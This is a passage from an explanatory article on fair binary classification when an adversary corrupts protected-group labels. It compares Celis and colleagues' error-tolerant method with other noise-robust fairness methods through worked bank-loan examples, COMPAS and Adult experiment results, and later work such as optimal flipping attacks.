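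For equal true-positive rates, Blum and colleagues show that the unavoidable excess error is of order √η. Suppose η = 0.01 and group B is 10% of the population, with 500 people who repay and 500 who default. The adversary adds about 100 forged members of group B who look like defaulters but are recorded as having repaid, so they make up about 17% of the group's apparent repayers. The learner can approve everyone in group B who looks like a defaulter, including the 500 real defaulters, for an error of 5%. If it rejects them instead, it must also reject 17% of the repayers in group A to keep the rates equal, for an error of about 7.6%.

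If false-positive rates must be equal as well, the loss can be as large as 50%. When group B is no larger than about η, the adversary can add a copy of each member of B with the opposite outcome. No classifier can then tell repayers from defaulters in group B, and a classifier with equal rates can do no better in group A.

Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem gives an excess error of order η, but the unfairness can become constant when a group is small. Blum and colleagues present their results as an improvement on a constant loss of accuracy in that paper, but the improvement from randomization is exact equality on the corrupted data at the same order of error.

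The larger losses come from requiring exact equality in corrupted data. The error-tolerant program avoids this by loosening its fairness constraint. In the example with true-positive rates, f* approves 500 repayers in group B, so λ = 0.05 is valid and the program's guarantee for nasty sample noise applies. Its excess error is then at most about 2%, compared with 5% when exact equality is required. However, it guarantees a ratio between the groups' true-positive rates of only about 0.11.

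## How does the method compare with others in experiments and in later research?

Worst-case bounds don't show how the error-tolerant program performs on real data, or whether methods built for random errors would do as well. Celis and colleagues compared the program with methods from five earlier papers, four of which assume random errors.

- *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* assumes that the learner knows how often each group's labels flip. It uses these rates to work backward from the recorded data to the true approval rates. This section calls it the flip-rate method.
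- Lamy and Zhong's group (2019) treat each recorded group as a random mixture of the true groups. Mixing makes groups look more alike, so their method tightens the allowed gap between them.
- Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2020) adjust the decisions of a finished classifier so that true-positive and false-positive rates match across groups. They don't correct for wrong labels, but they identify conditions under which the adjustment still improves fairness.
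- Wang and co-authors (2020) offer two methods. The "soft-weights" method learns the error pattern from extra data containing both true and recorded groups. The robust method demands fairness under every distribution within a known distance of the recorded one.

The fifth paper is Konstantinov and Lampert's, on malicious noise.

### Why knowing the error rates is not enough

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in two equal groups. A perfect classifier approves the 200 people in group A and the 250 in group B who would repay, so its statistical rate is 0.8. The adversary relabels 50 rejected people from group B as group A. That is 10% of group B and 5% of the data.

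| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Statistical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 200 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.80 |
| Recorded data | 200 of 550 | 250 of 450 | 0.65 |
| After the flip-rate correction | 172 of 500 | 278 of 500 | 0.62 |

The flip-rate method is given the fact that 10% of group B's labels changed, and it recovers the right group sizes. But it assumes that the changes affected approved and rejected people equally, so it also moves 28 approvals from A to B. This correction makes the perfect classifier look less fair than it does in the raw data, and a learner with τ = 0.8 rejects it.

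This is a case of a general theorem by Celis and colleagues. Its proof has a misprint that gives the classifier's true statistical rate as 1. Under the theorem, the flip-rate method has an excess error of at least 25 points. In the bank example, if the features reveal only who would repay, the most accurate classifier that passes the corrected test and approves at least one applicant misclassifies half of all applicants. Lamy and Zhong's method also fails, because it lowers the allowed gap in approval rates below 10 points, while the true gap is 10 and the recorded gap is 19.

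With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, the error-tolerant program requires a statistical rate of only 0.29 on the recorded data. The perfect classifier meets this requirement and makes no errors on that data, so the program selects it. Here the proof guarantees a true statistical rate of only about 0.03. The outcome is good because the most accurate classifier happens to be fair.

A second theorem covers Wang's robust method, with an example in which the adversary changes nothing. Take 10,000 applicants and η = 0.01:

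| | Type 1 (repay) | Type 2 (repay) | Type 3 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Group B | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Approving only type 2 gives both groups a 50% approval rate, with an error of 1%. The robust method must also allow for a distribution in which group A has 2,400 people of type 2 and 2,500 of type 3. No classifier that treats these types differently in group A can have exactly equal rates under both distributions, so the method must approve everyone or no one, and errs on at least 49% of applicants. The error-tolerant program would approve types 1 and 2, with no errors and a statistical rate of 0.96.

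The example depends on requiring exact equality. Allowing a gap of four percentage points would make the sensible classifier acceptable again. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against robust methods in general than the first theorem is against inverting flip rates.

### The synthetic test

In their experiments, Celis and colleagues used the tightened program, ErrTolerant+, to train linear classifiers on 70% of each dataset after altering group labels in that portion. They measured accuracy and fairness on the other 30%, where the group labels were correct.

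The main adversary computes the optimal fair classifier, then takes people in one group whom that classifier correctly rejects and relabels them as members of the other group, starting with the clearest rejections. A second version relabels people whom the classifier wrongly rejects.

The synthetic data had 1,000 samples in two equal groups, and τ was 0.8. For the main adversary, the table gives accuracy followed by statistical rate, both averaged over 50 runs.

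| | η = 0 | η = 3% | η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| Flip-rate method | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.859 / 0.79 | 0.799 / 0.80 |
| Error-tolerant method | 0.985 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.999 / 0.80 |

This setup is nearly the same as the bank example. At η = 5%, the adversary moves 10% of the group that has more positives, so the flip-rate correction gives an accurate classifier a statistical rate of about 0.62. The flip-rate method's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When the group under attack made up 85% of the data, the method's accuracy fell to about 0.68, while the error-tolerant method's accuracy stayed above 0.99.

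The first row of the table weakens the result because the unconstrained classifier already had a statistical rate of 0.8, so a learner that ignored fairness would have done just as well at every η. The test shows that an adversary can ruin the flip-rate method and that the error-tolerant method avoids this particular failure, but it does not show that the error-tolerant method makes an unfair classifier fairer.

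The reported statistical rate of 0.80 at η = 0 is also inconsistent with the paper's rule for choosing λ. Under that rule, the classifier would have to approve 98% of each group, so the rate could hardly be below 0.98. Either the experiments used a different λ, or the solver returned classifiers that violate the constraint. The second is possible because the implementation returns an infeasible classifier after ten failed attempts. The fairness guarantee would not cover such a classifier.

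### Tests on real data

The COMPAS dataset has records of 6,172 defendants, and a positive label means the person did not reoffend. Celis and colleagues used gender as the protected attribute. They set η to 3.5% (about 150 training records) for statistical rate and to 1.75% for false-positive rate. A smaller η is enough for false-positive rate because a classifier makes fewer false positives than positive predictions, so each relabeling has a larger effect.

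They varied the required fairness from loose to strict. The table gives fairness and then accuracy, averaged over 100 runs.

| | Statistical rate, main adversary | Statistical rate, second adversary | False-positive rate, main adversary | False-positive rate, second adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| Error-tolerant method | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
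| Awasthi's method | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.58 | at most 0.82 / about 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.59 |

Other methods scored well in some tests. Lamy and Zhong's method reached a statistical rate of 0.97 against the second adversary, with an accuracy of 0.57. When fairness was measured by false-positive rate, Wang's soft-weights method scored 0.87 with an accuracy of 0.64 against the main adversary, but only 0.76 against the second. No method beat the error-tolerant one on both fairness and accuracy in any of the four tests. Awasthi's method and Konstantinov and Lampert's were at a disadvantage because they were designed for other fairness metrics, but several of the competing methods received extra information, such as the error rate in each group.

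A trivial classifier that predicts nobody will reoffend is perfectly fair on both metrics and has an accuracy of about 0.55. The unconstrained classifier is 12 percentage points more accurate than this, and the error-tolerant classifier in the first column is only 5 points more accurate.

If a court used the unconstrained classifier for a random 42% of defendants and predicted no reoffending for the rest, its predictions would have an accuracy of about 0.60. Their statistical rate would be at least 0.92, because the share of defendants predicted not to reoffend would move toward 100% in both groups. This matches the error-tolerant method's result without using group labels, so an adversary who changes only those labels couldn't affect it. The paper did not include this baseline. Against the main adversary, Awasthi's method does slightly better than a mixture adjusted to an accuracy of 0.65,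 which would have a statistical rate of roughly 0.85.

The other real dataset was Adult, with about 45,000 people, a label for income above $50,000, and gender again as the protected attribute. Women with a positive label make up less than 4% of it, so an adversary with η = 4% could record all of them as men. At η = 1%, with an adversary that relabeled false positives, the error-tolerant method did about as well as Awasthi's method, Lamy and Zhong's method, and the flip-rate method, and better than Konstantinov and Lampert's. At 1.5%, Awasthi's method had the better trade-off. As η grew, the highest statistical rate that the error-tolerant method could reach also fell faster than the other methods' highest rates. Celis and colleagues attribute this to the method's protection against a worse adversary than the one in the experiment.

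Protecting against the worst case also reduces performance when errors are random. On COMPAS, with labels flipping independently at rates of 0 or 3.5% in each group, the error-tolerant method performed about as well as the two stochastic methods. Awasthi's method had the best trade-off in every setting, including the one with no errors. Celis and colleagues suggest this is probably because it makes no pessimistic allowance for errors and chooses from a richer class of classifiers. They also concede that methods for stochastic noise can do better when the errors are independent and their distribution is known, as in a survey that tells people to randomize their answers for privacy.

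### Were the attacks hard enough?

The classifiers in the tests were far fairer than the theory guarantees, with statistical rates of 0.91 and 0.92. For two groups of equal size with half of each approved, η = 3.5% and τ = 1, the stated bound for ErrTolerant+ is a statistical rate of 0.09, or 0.39 without the last simplification in the proof, ignoring sampling error in both cases. COMPAS has far fewer women than men, which lowers λ and weakens the guarantee further.

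This gap could mean the bounds are loose or the attacks were mild. Celis and colleagues say they did not design their adversaries as worst cases. The attacks make fair classifiers look unfair, although the paper describes the adversaries as trying to make classifiers look fairer than they are. In the synthetic data, the main adversary removes rejected people from the group that already has the higher approval rate, which widens the apparent gap between the groups. On COMPAS, Celis and colleagues chose η so that the optimal fair classifier's apparent statistical rate would fall from 0.9 to below 0.78. Such attacks mainly threaten accuracy, and testing the fairness guarantee requires an adversary that makes an unfair classifier look fair.

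Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, built such an attack. Their learner requires equal true-positive rates, and the attacker may change outcomes and group labels. They asked how little the attacker must change to make the learner output a chosen classifier. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of the whole population who would repay and are approved in groups 1 and 2, and r₁ and r₂ the shares who would repay and are rejected. Making the classifier look perfectly fair requires changing at least a fraction

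|r₁a₂ − a₁r₂| / max(r₁ + r₂, a₁ + a₂)

of the data, and changing group labels alone can achieve this minimum. If the chosen classifier is the single most accurate one, the attacker needs essentially no more than this to make a learner that demands perfect fairness select it.

Suppose 10,000 applicants include 2,500 people in each group who would repay. The most accurate classifier approves 2,000 of them in group 1 and 1,500 in group 2, so its true-positive rates are 80% and 60%. The formula gives 3.6%. If the attacker relabels 357 rejected applicants who would repay from group 2 as group 1, both rates appear to be 70%.

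Jo and colleagues changed the group labels of 3.2% of the samples in a synthetic dataset and compared the effect on three fair learning methods. The attack made the output significantly unfair, including that of the error-tolerant method and of FR-Train, a robust method that had a clean validation set.

This result is compatible with the 2021 theorem, whose fairness guarantee is weak at such error rates. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the program could accept the unfair classifier even without an attack. With τ = 0.8, η = 0.036 and λ = 0.15, it only requires the measured ratio between the true-positive rates to be at least 0.30, and the unfair classifier's ratio on clean data is 0.75.

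### The problem of not knowing η

Celis and colleagues gave the learner the true η in all of their own tests. A user would have to estimate it, and the synthetic test shows that an error in the estimate can change the result. At η = 5%, the accurate classifier has an apparent statistical rate of about 0.65. With the paper's rule for λ and Δ = 0.01, ErrTolerant+ sets its threshold at 0.63 and accepts the classifier. If the learner were given an η of 3% instead, the threshold would be 0.68 and ErrTolerant+ would reject the classifier, much as the flip-rate method does. Overestimating η loosens the fairness constraint more than necessary.

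Estimating η is easier than estimating a pattern of errors. If an auditor checks the group labels on 1,000 randomly chosen records and finds 20 wrong, η is probably close to 2%, no matter who changed the labels or why. But the auditor needs a reliable source for those people's true groups, which is often missing when the recorded labels are guesses.

### Later methods

Later work has extended the problem to other tasks, often with different assumptions about the errors. In 2022, Mehrotra and Vishnoi proposed a method for fair rankings with noisy group labels. It goes back to assuming that errors are random and independent, and it uses information about their probabilities.

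Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied classifiers that output a score. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A fair classifier should have the same AUC whichever groups the two cases come from. Wu and colleagues first flipped up to half of the group labels in Adult and in a dataset of deepfake videos, and found that existing fairness methods gave much less fair results as the errors increased.

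Wu and colleagues' method adapts Wang's robust approach. It assumes a bound γ on the distance between the true and recorded distributions for each pair of groups. If a classifier meets the fairness condition on the recorded data, its violation on the true data is at most γ. To remove this violation, the method requires fairness under every distribution within γ of the recorded one. Wu and colleagues estimate γ from the share of wrong labels, using a pretrained model that handles both images and text, so they face a problem similar to that of estimating η. In their experiments, the method preserved AUC fairness better than existing methods on both tabular and image data.

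The condition has the same weakness as the robust method in the example with three types. It requires that no pair of groups have an AUC above the overall AUC, even after a shift of size γ in that pair's favor. But the overall AUC is an average of the pairs' AUCs, so they cannot all be below it. No classifier meets the condition exactly unless its ranking is perfect or degenerate, so training can only approximate it.

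Some newer fairness methods are tested with wrong labels only as a robustness check. *FairSplit* (2026) needs group labels during training and does not correct for errors in them. When 10% of the labels in a dataset of celebrity faces were flipped at random, the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates was 28 percentage points, and most of the method's benefit remained. With 30% flipped, close to the error rate of surname-based guessing in Dasanaike's sample, the gap was 53 points and the benefit had disappeared. The test used only independent flips, so it does not show how few labels an adversary would need to change.
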